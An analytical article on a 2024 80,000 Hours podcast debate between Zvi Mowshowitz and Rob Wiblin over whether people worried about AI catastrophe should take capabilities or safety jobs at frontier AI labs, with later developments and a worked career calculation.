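# Zvi Mowshowitz and Rob Wiblin on taking jobs at frontier AI labs (80,000 Hours Podcast #184, 2024)

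## The episode, the two speakers and the advice in dispute

In episode 184 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed the writer Zvi Mowshowitz for about three and a half hours about artificial intelligence and American public policy. They spent about 35 minutes on whether people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe should take jobs at the companies building the most powerful AI models. Mowshowitz said they should not take jobs that make the models more powerful, and called the guidelines 80,000 Hours gave its readers on the matter "very wrong". Wiblin defended the view that the question is complicated.

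Mowshowitz and Wiblin spoke on 1 February 2024, according to Wiblin's introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, and Wiblin and the producer Keiran Harris released the recording on 11 April. Sleeper agents are AI models that behave normally until a hidden trigger sets them off, and the two first discuss an Anthropic paper about them. The exchange about jobs runs from 55:45 to 1:30:16. When 80,000 Hours announced the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, it listed this exchange first among the excerpts. A year later, Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) replayed part of it in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, with a summary describing Mowshowitz as "against working at AI companies except in some safety roles". The summary is close to what he said but omits an allowance he made for Anthropic.

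### The organisation, the speakers and some terms

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2011 and named it after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Besides the podcast, it publishes guides to particular careers, advises people one to one and runs a public job board of selected vacancies. It belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Since 2016 it has ranked the arrival of powerful AI as the most pressing problem. Its advice on AI jobs has consequences because many readers act on what it publishes. By early 2026, more than 3,000 people had told the organisation that they had significantly changed their career plans because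 of it.

Wiblin studied genetics and economics and worked as a research economist for the Australian government. He held senior posts at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford before joining 80,000 Hours in 2015.

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with long weekly summaries of AI news, and covered Covid-19 in a similar way during the pandemic. He was previously a trader at Jane Street Capital, the chief executive of a healthcare startup and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His views on AI go back to a debate between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI, past a certain level, would rapidly make itself far more capable. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was plainly right on the main point, and that almost all possible outcomes would be very bad, with everyone dead. His career advice starts from that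 estimate of the danger. Most of his charitable giving has gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and to an allied group.

Frontier labs are the companies building the most capable AI models, which in this conversation means OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. Safety work aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. It includes information security and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Career capital is the skills, knowledge, connections and reputation that a job gives someone for later work.

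### The advice as it stood in early 2024

Mowshowitz did not name the document he had in mind. Wiblin took him to mean an article, evidently the career review that 80,000 Hours (2023) first published on 20 June 2023. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, wrote it. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* records that he had been a policy adviser in the British government. The text hardly changed until August 2024, except that "company" replaced "lab" in many places. 80,000 Hours then rewrote it as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

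In that earlier 80,000 Hours text, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, Hilton's overall recommendation was "it's complicated". A lab job might be the most useful thing some readers could do, but for some people, some of the jobs might be very harmful. Hilton's arguments in favour were the many roles that could reduce risks from AI, the chance to shape a lab's governance, security and standards, and career capital that was "among the best and most robust" for work on AI. The arguments against were the fierce competition for places, the risk of helping to build harmful systems, and the stress of having to ask repeatedly whether one's own job does harm.

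On capabilities work the review came down, mildly, on the side of caution. Other things being equal, Hilton preferred slower progress, since the sooner dangerous systems arrive, the less time society has to prepare for them. He then set out four reasons for doubt:

- The line between capabilities research and safety research is very blurred, and people have a poor record of predicting which research will later help safety.
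- Faster progress by the existing labs might keep less careful projects out of the field.
- Some work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous.
- Slowing down now could produce a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI jump ahead quickly once software catches up.

He judged the loss of time to be the weightier consideration, and concluded that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful".

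Hilton thought many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. People early in their careers have little direct effect either way, so what they learn usually matters more than what they produce. He left open whether a person may take a seriously harmful job in order to do more good overall. He guessed that 80,000 Hours was right to sometimes recommend roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, but added that "we could easily change our minds on this".

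In the review, Hilton also told readers not to work on making the training of very large models more efficient unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. He suspected that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising roles tended to do harm by adding to hype. He thought that people unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at a lab, and neither should anyone who could not afford to leave. He suggested having enough savings to last six to twelve months.

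Hilton gave almost no guidance on which lab to choose. He said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk more seriously than their competitors, but he would not rank them. When 80,000 Hours reposted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the choice of lab seemed important and urged the organisation to be more opinionated. 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view. In the same discussion, Hilton called engineering at a top lab one of the best ways to build technical skills, but he was more sceptical that an employee could push a lab towards safe decisions. Mowshowitz would later attack both justifications for working at a lab.

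### What the experts had told 80,000 Hours

The review drew on a survey, *Anonymous advice*, in which 80,000 Hours staff asked the 22 people they considered best informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in full without names. Their reasons are more informative than the number on each side, which is weak evidence of expert opinion in general because the staff chose people known to hold a range of views and half of those asked did not reply.

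Three of the eleven experts advised against capabilities work. Expert 3 thought capabilities were advancing faster than alignment, so capabilities work mainly brought destruction closer, and made exceptions only for work kept strictly private. Expert 5 objected above all to publishing advances and getting new entrants excited, and advised readers to find an employer that keeps its research closed and stays behind the leading edge. Expert 9 argued that the field is small and its talent concentrated, so a gifted researcher who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up alignment and slows the race.

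Five of the experts were open to such roles, two of them only on conditions. Expert 1 thought the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than the employee's contribution does harm, even if capabilities work is quite bad overall. Expert 8 tried to estimate the size of that contribution by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add a six-thousandth. Expert 10 thought that effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities. Expert 4 would accept a capabilities job taken to learn, so long as the person stayed friends with people worried about AI and kept reading about the risk. Expert 4 feared value drift, a change in someone's aims caused by surroundings and incentives rather than good arguments. Expert 11 cared most about good faith between the leading labs and favoured the job for someone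 who could noticeably improve that good faith, but thought anyone unable to judge whether they were doing so should avoid capabilities research.

The other three fall in between. Expert 2 pointed out that parts of safety research are closely tied to capabilities and still worth doing. Expert 7 advised being sceptical by default and making exceptions where the payoff is large. Expert 6 thought one could learn little from the label "capabilities" about whether a project was good or bad, but warned against work on the bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Expert 6 said to avoid such work "even if there is a learning or career upside", unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful precautions.

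Hilton repeated Expert 6's description of the risky technical work almost word for word, but his exception was different and looser because it depended on how the applicant felt about the company. For this kind of work, at least, Mowshowitz's objection to the career capital argument had a precedent in 80,000 Hours' own survey.

### What Mowshowitz said, role by role and lab by lab

Wiblin asked separately about alignment roles at the labs and about roles there of any kind. On alignment roles, Mowshowitz said a worried person "absolutely can" take a safety job at a lab, provided that they have looked into the lab and found its safety work genuine, that the work will not in effect end up as capabilities work, and that the job consists of doing safety work rather than just having a safety title.

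He objected, however, to capabilities work at OpenAI or DeepMind. He described applicants who join to build career capital or to have a good influence on the lab's attitude to safety, while working directly on the technology that worried people want stopped or delayed as long as possible. He called that position "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his picture of the danger. He estimated that hundreds of people, perhaps the low thousands, are pushing the frontier forward in dangerous ways, and thought it easy to avoid being one of them because plenty of other employers offer experience with AI. He did not call these people bad, since they presumably see the world differently and have reasons to think the work is good.

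Mowshowitz said that one can reasonably consider a position at Anthropic after talking to its staff, judging what the company actually does and learning things outsiders do not know, if one is also "willing to walk out the door immediately" when asked to do something that is not good. He did not specify whether he meant capabilities roles, but he had just approved safety positions at all the labs, so the remark would add little if it covered only those. Later in the segment, however, he named Anthropic alongside OpenAI and DeepMind as a place where people advance the frontier. He was probably leaving room for individual judgement at Anthropic, but not for capabilities staff at the other two.

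He called himself a moderate, which fits the range of opinion he described. He said some people think one should have nothing to do with any of these labs for any reason, or should not build AI products at all. He had heard such views from reasonable people within the past week, and considered them "highly reasonable positions to take". He placed people who go wherever the action is and trust that their presence will help at the opposite extreme. He thought this approach was probably wrong even for someone entirely trustworthy, and added that people should not trust themselves that much.

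Everything Mowshowitz said against capabilities jobs depends on the listener believing that the work is harmful, a condition he stated more than once. If some 2,000 people in the world are "actively working to destroy it", he said, then asking someone to get their career capital elsewhere is asking very little. But he said that anyone who believes advancing the frontier is good has "every right" to reject his model of the world, and that such a person does nothing wrong by taking the job. He asked those who do think the work is harmful to imagine a job that is just as bad but whose victims are alive now and in plain view, and to consider whether they would take it for the same reasons.

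Mowshowitz is therefore asking 80,000 Hours to be consistent, and the strength of his argument depends on the size of the harm. Hilton had written that advancing capabilities was probably harmful, so the organisation could not simply reject the premise. But Mowshowitz made a much stronger claim when he described the work of the 2,000 as the most destructive job per unit of effort. A reader who expects a junior engineer to do slight harm can weigh it against later benefits without obvious absurdity. The comparison with a world-destroying job is fully persuasive only to someone who shares his view of how much damage each additional employee does.

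### Wiblin's first reply

Wiblin began by saying that 80,000 Hours' position on capabilities jobs was "it's complicated", because the people it consults, who agree to a reasonable extent on most career questions, are "all across the map" on this one. Mowshowitz thought it insane to take these jobs, while others whose judgement Wiblin normally respects thought it insane not to take basically any role at a lab. Wiblin had no very strong view himself and thought people should think it through on their own.

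The survey supports Wiblin's claim that advisers disagree, but none of its eleven printed answers recommends taking a job regardless of what it involves. Expert 1, among the more encouraging, warned against fundraising and publicity jobs that build hype, and Expert 8 wanted there to be other good reasons for choosing the work. Wiblin may well have heard the more permissive opinion in private. Disagreement among advisers is still a reason for doubt, and Mowshowitz accepted part of Wiblin's conclusion, that people should do their own research, talk to the staff and decide what they think would help. He objected to people taking a job after deciding that the work is harmful. Wiblin thought that some considerations, chiefly career capital, made even this "at least not crazy".

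## Doing capabilities work first and safety work later

Wiblin argued that capabilities work can build career capital for later safety work. Someone who wants to understand how AGI will be built, he said, could hardly find a better place to learn than OpenAI or a similar company. He also argued that because far more people and money go into capabilities than into safety, one extra person enlarges the capabilities effort by a smaller fraction than the safety effort. Someone who spends a few years on capabilities and then moves to safety, with a frontier lab's training and prestige, may therefore do more good later than harm at first. Wiblin granted for the sake of argument that speeding up capabilities is harmful, and he added the condition that the person must be truly committed to switching.

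Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' survey had made much the same argument, counting conference authors to show how little one more researcher adds. Expert 8 also said what Wiblin did not, that bringing powerful AI forward today does not reduce safety much. Anyone who thinks the lost time is very harmful will reach a different conclusion from the same headcounts.

### Whom the new employee joins, and whom they replace

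Mowshowitz thought Wiblin was counting the wrong people, because most work on AI capabilities has little to do with building the best possible next model, and the group that does build it is small. OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees in all departments, he said, and only a fraction of them worked on GPT-5, its unreleased next flagship model. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gave similar figures, apparently from late 2023, of 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic. Someone who joins the group building the next model therefore adds a substantial percentage to it.

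Mowshowitz also rejected replaceability, the claim that taking a job changes little because someone else would have done it. Wiblin had not relied on this claim, but it is a common defence of lab jobs. Mowshowitz understood that the labs compete for talent and in effect hire everyone above a certain threshold, so a person who meets it speeds up the work without displacing anyone. He allowed that this would no longer hold if tens of thousands of qualified people applied at once.

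80,000 Hours now largely agrees with him. The current version of its career review says the replaceability argument isn't "that strong", because a job offer is a reason to think that the successful candidate will do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. The organisation also takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the labs are short of talent. More recent pay figures also suggest a shortage. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, put the cost of the subsidiary's 110 employees at £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. A company that could easily find equally good substitutes would have little reason to pay so much, although share awards also reflect the company's rising value.

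Mowshowitz conceded that people learn more and faster at the frontier, but said that this "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would justify things nobody accepts. The objection is fair if the advice is only to go wherever one learns most, since a chemist might learn most in a nerve gas programme. It is less fair to Wiblin, whose argument also requires the harm to be small compared with the later benefit. Some harmful jobs would fail that condition, and whether capabilities work meets it depends on how large the harm and the benefit are.

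### One more person on each team

Setting careers aside, Wiblin then asked Mowshowitz to suppose that the GPT-5 team was creating the problem and that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, was helping to fix it. He asked whether Mowshowitz would accept hiring two equally able people, one for each team.

Mowshowitz saw no obvious answer but guessed that it was a bad trade. He reasoned that OpenAI's alignment researchers belong to a larger pool of people across the field who cooperate with one another, so one more adds little, while its capabilities team is in some sense alone at the front of the race, so one more there moves the frontier noticeably. Wiblin was also unsure but suspected that it was a good trade. They were comparing each hire with groups of different sizes. If there are 300 safety researchers and 2,000 relevant capabilities staff,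 a safety hire adds proportionally nearly seven times as much as a capabilities hire. If only the couple of hundred people on the GPT-5 team count as capabilities staff, the capabilities hire adds proportionally more.

Mowshowitz was much surer that people should not work on capabilities first and safety later. He said that after several years on capabilities, they should not be confident that they will still care about alignment as they did, because a company's culture changes its staff more than they expect. They also should not be confident that they will end up expanding the Superalignment team, or that the company will let them do so in any meaningful sense. Their safety work would also come when the field is larger and one more person contributes less.

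### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers makes these objections easier to weigh. One person does safety work for 13 years. Another does capabilities work for 3 years and then, if they switch, does safety work for 10 years and is 50% more productive because of what they learned. There are 300 safety workers and 2,000 capabilities workers, and speeding up capabilities by 1% does as much harm as speeding up safety by 1% does good.

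The direct route yields 13 years of safety work. The detour yields 15 years (10 years at one and a half times the output) multiplied by the chance of switching, minus the harm done in the first 3 years, which equals 0.45 of a year of safety work (3 × 300/2,000). The detour is therefore better only if the chance of switching exceeds about 90%. With 300 capabilities workers instead of 2,000, the harm rises to 3 years, and the direct route is better even if the switch is certain. With a certain switch, the two routes break even at 450 capabilities workers.

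| Assumption changed, with the others as above | Chance of switching needed |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 6,000 capabilities workers | 88% |
| 300 capabilities workers | Never pays |
| Experience doubles later productivity | 67% |
| Experience adds only 30% | Never pays |
| The safety field doubles to 600 after 3 years | Never pays |
| Only 8 useful years remain in total | Never pays |
| No safety job for 3 years; the alternative job is harmless but teaches nothing useful | 70% |
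| No safety job for 3 years; the alternative job is harmless and adds 25% to later productivity | 86% |

Wiblin and Mowshowitz argued most about the size of the capabilities workforce, but it matters less than one might expect unless it is in the hundreds. Even if the capabilities work did no harm, the person would need an 87% chance of switching to safety for the detour to be worthwhile, because they give up three years of safety work. On these numbers, growth in the field, which Mowshowitz mentioned almost in passing, is enough to make the detour not worthwhile. The detour is also never worthwhile if speeding up capabilities by a given percentage is more than about four and a half times as bad as speeding up safety by the same percentage is good. Mowshowitz implies a heavy weight on harm when he describes frontier work as the most destructive job per unit of effort.

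The result also depends on a safety job being available now. Many people who consider the detour can't get one yet, so they would give up much less by taking it. The last two rows of the table assume that someone who takes a harmless job first is certain to move to safety work afterwards. If that person is as likely to lose interest as the lab employee, the 86% in the last row falls to 18%. Mowshowitz's argument therefore depends on frontier labs being worse than other employers at keeping people committed to safety, not just on all jobs changing people.

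### Getting the experience elsewhere

Wiblin expected people to lose a good deal of career capital by working anywhere but a leading lab. Mowshowitz repeated that other employers offer experience with AI, and added that their employees contribute "orders of magnitude less" to the danger.

Mowshowitz was also sceptical of thinking in terms of career capital. He associated it with a ladder of school, college and respectable jobs, each taken for its reputation, and he thought that AI in particular rewards real skills and the ability to build things. He had acquired whatever career capital he had by accident, in strange ways, and did not want his own children to get a doctorate and then join a corporation for its reputation. He also thought that spending years accumulating credentials warps people.

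This answer is more convincing about prestige than about knowledge. Mowshowitz had already admitted that people learn faster at the frontier, and someone who wants to study how the largest models behave may not find a substitute at a company that builds applications on them. His own career as a writer is also weak evidence for a would-be research engineer, who may need a record of work on large systems. Expert 1 in 80,000 Hours' survey, who favoured lab jobs for junior people, suggested asking the labs about their safety teams before assuming that a capabilities job is the only option. Expert 1 also warned that people in comfortable capabilities jobs with regular promotions may, through inertia, never get round to the most important safety work.

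The current review still ranks frontier labs among the best places to gain career capital for work on AI safety, but 80,000 Hours lists drawbacks that Wiblin did not mention. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former lab employee, especially one who still owns shares in the company, and pay that rewards staying makes it harder to leave on time. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used departing employees' equity to make them promise not to criticise the company. Working there could have made it harder to move into public criticism or independent testing of AI companies.

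### The labs since the interview

Mowshowitz's doubt about OpenAI's Superalignment team proved right within four months. OpenAI had launched the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

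*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said the company had never settled how to count the 20%, so it could have meant an equal amount each year or very little until the fourth year. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned; the sixth said it had existed from the start. All six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including its cofounder John Schulman.

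If someone had joined the GPT-5 team on the day of the interview, planning to move to Superalignment after three years, Superalignment would have been gone before they could move. The chip shortage also supports Mowshowitz's guess about the paired hire, because another researcher adds less than the headcount suggests if the team cannot run its experiments. Mowshowitz did not give this reason himself. But the episode also counts against going straight into safety jobs at labs, which Mowshowitz approved of, because people who had joined Superalignment directly lost that job too. A fair calculation would therefore also subtract something from the 13 years of uninterrupted safety work.

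His picture of a tiny frontier workforce is out of date. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short item on the confidential draft prospectus that Anthropic submitted in June 2026, put the company's staff at roughly 5,000, up from 300 in late 2023. The figure is unconfirmed and covers every department, not just the people advancing the frontier. If that group has grown at a similar rate, each new engineer is now a much smaller part of it. That strengthens Wiblin's argument about the paired hire, but it barely helps the case for a detour through capabilities work, which requires a close to 90% chance of later switching to safety even when the workforce is very large.

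AI-written code makes one engineer's share harder to estimate. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the company's model Claude now writes 90% of its own code. An engineer's share depends on how the AI systems are directed, not only on how much code they write. If every engineer directs the same amount of AI labour, each one's share of the total stays the same while the total grows. If the AI systems need little direction, the share of an ordinary engineer shrinks, and progress depends more on computing power and on the few people who choose what to try. Safety researchers use the same tools, so the balance between safety and capabilities could shift either way.

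The effect on timing is clearer, and it counts against doing capabilities work first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On the numbers above, a person needs nearly ten useful working years for three years of preparation to be worthwhile, even if they are certain to switch. Qureshi reports that Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, sketched timelines of a couple of years to a few decades for AI to outperform people at most tasks. At the short end, there would be no time for the safety work. Practice at writing code might also be worth less after those three years than at the start.

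### Tobacco, private jets and factory farms

Mowshowitz also objected on moral grounds. He said that doing active harm now in the hope of helping later is "just not how morality works", and compared it to joining the tobacco company Philip Morris to be in a position to do good. When Wiblin asked whether he meant a strict prohibition, Mowshowitz said that a ban on every job that does any harm would be too harsh, but that people should think in roughly that way.

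The tobacco comparison fits in one respect: in both cases the job is certain and the later benefit is only possible. 80,000 Hours would have trouble rejecting the comparison, because *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which it published, includes marketing and product research for smoking in a tentative list of jobs whose harms are probably too great. The comparison is weaker on what the jobs teach and how much harm they do. Selling cigarettes teaches little that a public health campaigner could not learn elsewhere, whereas training large models is close to what many safety researchers do. Tobacco's harm is also better established than the harm from one more AI engineer, which depends on disputed forecasts.

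Wiblin said that people normally reason this way about harmful work, and that this is probably for the best, since offsetting would let them excuse terrible things. Mowshowitz then compared two people who fly by private jet. He accepted the case of the one who buys carbon offsets for each flight, but rejected that of the one who flies now because it helps in business and intends to take up climate advocacy after making a trillion dollars.

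This is Mowshowitz's best analogy, because it explains why he found the paired hire a hard case and the detour an easy one. When two people are hired at once, as when someone buys an offset with a flight, the good comes at the same time as the harm, and nobody has to trust a promise. In the detour, the good depends on a promise made by someone whom years of work and pay will have changed. The analogy also shows that Mowshowitz did not object to offsetting as such. But it leaves out what people learn at the lab. Wiblin's whole case was that the harmful job improves the later work, whereas flying does not make anyone a better climate advocate.

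Wiblin offered a case without that defect. He had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, did not film secretly, and later used what they learned at an advocacy organisation. He suggested that such an organisation might lack knowledge of how people in the industry think, what they fear and which arguments appeal to them. He did not know whether the plan was wise, but could not dismiss it out of hand.

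Mowshowitz tried to see the job as the advocates would, as work in a torture factory that makes the torture more profitable, and said the thought made him sick. He could understand going undercover to photograph the conditions. He allowed that the plan might be right in some situations for someone sure they would stick to it, but said he would never do it himself. Wiblin sympathised, and said that if he met someone who had done it and now worked in advocacy, he would be impressed but would not know whether they were crazy or brilliant.

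The farm case shows that working for an industry one thinks monstrous is not obviously absurd, but it is weak evidence that the strategy works, because Wiblin was repeating what he had heard and gave no results. It also differs from the AI case in two ways that favour Mowshowitz. An advocate may have no other way to learn how farming executives think, while AI engineers have many other employers to learn from. One more manager also changes a vast industry's output very little, whereas Mowshowitz believed that one more engineer at the frontier changes the pace of AI development. His revulsion is a reason to distrust the plan, but does not show that it would fail.

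In its article on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, but looks for exceptions where the benefits are about 100 times the harms. It treats this figure as rough and says it could be 10 or 1,000, depending on a person's moral views. For lower ratios, it asks whether the harm is a means to the good or only a side effect, and whether the people harmed consented. In the illustrative calculation, an engineer who is certain to switch to safety gains 2 years of safety work over the direct route, against a harm of 0.45. The ratio is between four and five, far below 100. The harm could be called a side effect of learning, and 80,000 Hours accepts ratios as low as two to five for side effects. But the people whom the engineer puts at risk have not consented, which the organisation counts against taking the job.

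80,000 Hours is less strict in its advice on AI labs. In a footnote to the current review, it sets out the detour argument, quotes Expert 8 in support, and says it is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends trying hard to find another way, such as building career capital somewhere else, as Mowshowitz had asked. But it considers it "too extreme and dogmatic" to rule out all harm in a plan to do more good, and tells readers who face the choice to think very carefully and talk to others.

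## Changing a lab from inside, and whether speeding up AI does harm

Wiblin then raised an argument for joining a lab that does not depend on leaving it later. Someone worried about AI could take any role at a frontier lab, talk to colleagues about the risk and gradually shift opinion inside the company. Wiblin predicted that Mowshowitz would hate the argument and was sceptical of it himself, but he saw two points in its favour. The first was that OpenAI's staff seemed to have swayed the outcome when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The second was that if everyone who fears a catastrophe stays away, except perhaps for one safety team, the rest of the company will be people who are not worried, and its culture will dismiss the danger.

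Mowshowitz returned to the comparison with factory farming, saying that no animal advocate would join a farming company to argue from within for slightly bigger cages on the grounds that otherwise nobody there would care about animals. Wiblin agreed about farms but thought AI was different, because nobody really knows how dangerous it is and opinions will change as evidence comes in. Mowshowitz granted that this made the plan "marginally less crazy". Wiblin's distinction deserves more weight than that, because people at a lab disagree largely about what will happen, which evidence can change, whereas people at a factory farm already know what happens to the animals and disagree about whether it matters.

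Mowshowitz next objected that he would not believe a colleague who called the work disastrous while helping to build the system every day, because someone who really believed that would not do the job. This inference is too hasty, since a person may think, without hypocrisy, that the technology will arrive whoever builds it and that their own lab is the least bad place for it. But colleagues may still find such a person less persuasive than someone who gave up the salary.

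He also expected the company to change newcomers' views before they had any effect on it. Stock options give them a financial reason to change their minds, the people around them are enthusiastic, and their daily work is pushing the models forward. Mowshowitz would doubt that someone still in the job after three years held the beliefs they had arrived with.

Wiblin conceded most of this. He thought few people with a minority view ever raise it with colleagues who will hate it. They can always find a plausible reason to wait until they have more influence, and by then they may no longer believe it. Mowshowitz agreed that people learn not to be too loud and wait for a moment that never comes, so the lab just gains another worker. Wiblin said this "greatly attenuates" his enthusiasm. He still thought someone in the right position could have an impact this way, and was more optimistic than Mowshowitz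 about how much, but he would not take a job for this reason alone.

The argument is stronger for a group than for an individual. Suppose that everyone on a team of 50 drifts towards the team's average opinion. One worried newcomer moves that average by 2% and ends up agreeing almost entirely with the other 49. If ten of the 50 are worried, the average moves by 20%, and each of the ten has nine colleagues who share the concern. An adviser with thousands of readers, like 80,000 Hours, might therefore give the argument more weight than any one applicant should, although ten worried engineers also do ten times as much capabilities work as one.

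### The power of staff at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, and the board agreed within four days. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the story from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had taken complaints about Altman's management to the board, but she was the first to sign the letter. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed it. Most of the directors who had decided to dismiss Altman later left the board.

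Nearly all the staff used a threat to work elsewhere to bring back a chief executive. That shows they had power, but it is poor evidence that a worried minority could make a lab more careful. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's later testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. If the directors had hoped to curb such conduct, the staff's victory made that harder. Employees have since prevailed over a senior executive as well. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe the company's politics.

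### Immoral mazes

Mowshowitz's distrust of large employers goes back to Immoral Mazes, a book-length series of essays that he mentioned in the interview. He uses "maze" to mean an organisation with many layers of management, where people advance more by looking good to their superiors than by doing useful work. He took the idea from *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. People in a maze gradually come to care deeply about small differences in status, their skills become worthless outside the company, and their friends and family start to rely on the income and the appearance of security. Mowshowitz thinks a middle manager can do little beyond not making things worse, and that even a chief executive finds reform extraordinarily difficult. He advises people inside a maze to quit, ideally the same day.

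In 2024 he partly exempted OpenAI because it was new and moved fast. That exemption is weaker now that OpenAI is larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes LinkedIn counts of about 10,500 people at OpenAI and 5,600 at Anthropic. But the theory describes managers, and he supports it partly with his own career, including five years at a company that he watched turn into a maze. A researcher who manages nobody may be less exposed, though the management above them can still be a maze.

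An employee's values can drift even at a lab that is not a maze. Bilal Chughtai collected arguments about lab jobs before joining a frontier lab's safety team. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025), he expected a new employee's views to move towards the median of the people they talk to and read. He thought this was mostly bad, but noted that the lab's staff might be right and the newcomer wrong. He worried more about equity at OpenAI and Anthropic, which employees could sell only rarely, than about shares at Google or Meta, which they can sell at any time. Someone who cannot sell keeps a financial interest in the company's success for longer.

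### Whether extra capabilities work is neutral

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that capabilities work does harm. Wiblin pointed out that some very smart people who fear existential risk think it makes little difference whether a few more or fewer people do this work, and that some of them don't work at labs, so they aren't justifying their own jobs. He asked Mowshowitz about their main argument, the hardware overhang.

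On this view, computing power grows at its own pace and determines what AI can do, so holding back the software only lets unused power pile up. If the available computing power doubles every year and developers stop for two years, the first model after the pause can use four times as much power as the last one before it. Without the pause, there would have been two smaller steps, with time to adjust between them. Wiblin found the idea of speeding up now in order to slow down later "slightly too cute by half".

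Mowshowitz gave the argument some weight but denied that hardware grows independently of software. Better models make computing power more valuable, so people buy more of it and put more effort into improving chips. If the pause in the example dampened demand so that computing power grew by 40% a year instead of 100%, it would only double over two years, and the jump would be no larger than in a normal year. He also thought developers gain detailed expertise by working with models, which lets them get more out of any given hardware. The scale of investment since then fits his account of demand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and it is hard to imagine investors making that bet without impressive models.

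Mowshowitz then argued that people who believe only hardware matters should be trying to slow hardware down, and he saw no sign that they were. "Why are you working at OpenAI?" he asked. Wiblin found the point very interesting and said that slower progress in chips would be great, although he owned shares in several semiconductor companies. Mowshowitz thought the shares were probably harmless, since the chipmaker Nvidia does not lack capital. But Wiblin doubted that one person could have any meaningful effect on an industry that extends far beyond AI.

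That doubt partly answers Mowshowitz. A person can believe that hardware sets the pace and still have no practical way to slow hardware progress. His question is a stronger objection to the claim that lab work actively helps than to the more modest claim Wiblin had asked about, that the work is harmless. If software ends up wherever hardware allows, an engineer contributes almost nothing to safety by writing it sooner. There are also more options than Wiblin suggested. In his 2026 post, Mowshowitz supported better enforcement of chip export controls, a field in which people can make a career, although such controls may do more to change who gets the chips than how many there are.

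Wiblin also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose judgement he takes very seriously. As Wiblin understood him, Christiano would welcome a general slowdown, with people everywhere working only on Mondays and Tuesdays, but thought it unclear whether slowing things a little in one place matters much. This view is not a positive reason to do capabilities work, and it conflicts with Mowshowitz's belief that so few people work at the frontier that each one matters.

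When Wiblin asked him for the best case for going faster, Mowshowitz said that races between labs are extremely harmful, so it would be good for a lab that understands the danger to get far ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. He called this reasoning legitimate but did not accept it. Chughtai adds that the argument cannot be true for every lab at once. Each worried engineer who joins a different company shrinks the leader's margin. Rivalry between labs with safety-minded founders may also have brought the danger closer. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the contest between those two companies. A lead also helps only if the company is willing to give it up, and Mowshowitz, writing in 2026, rarely expected that.

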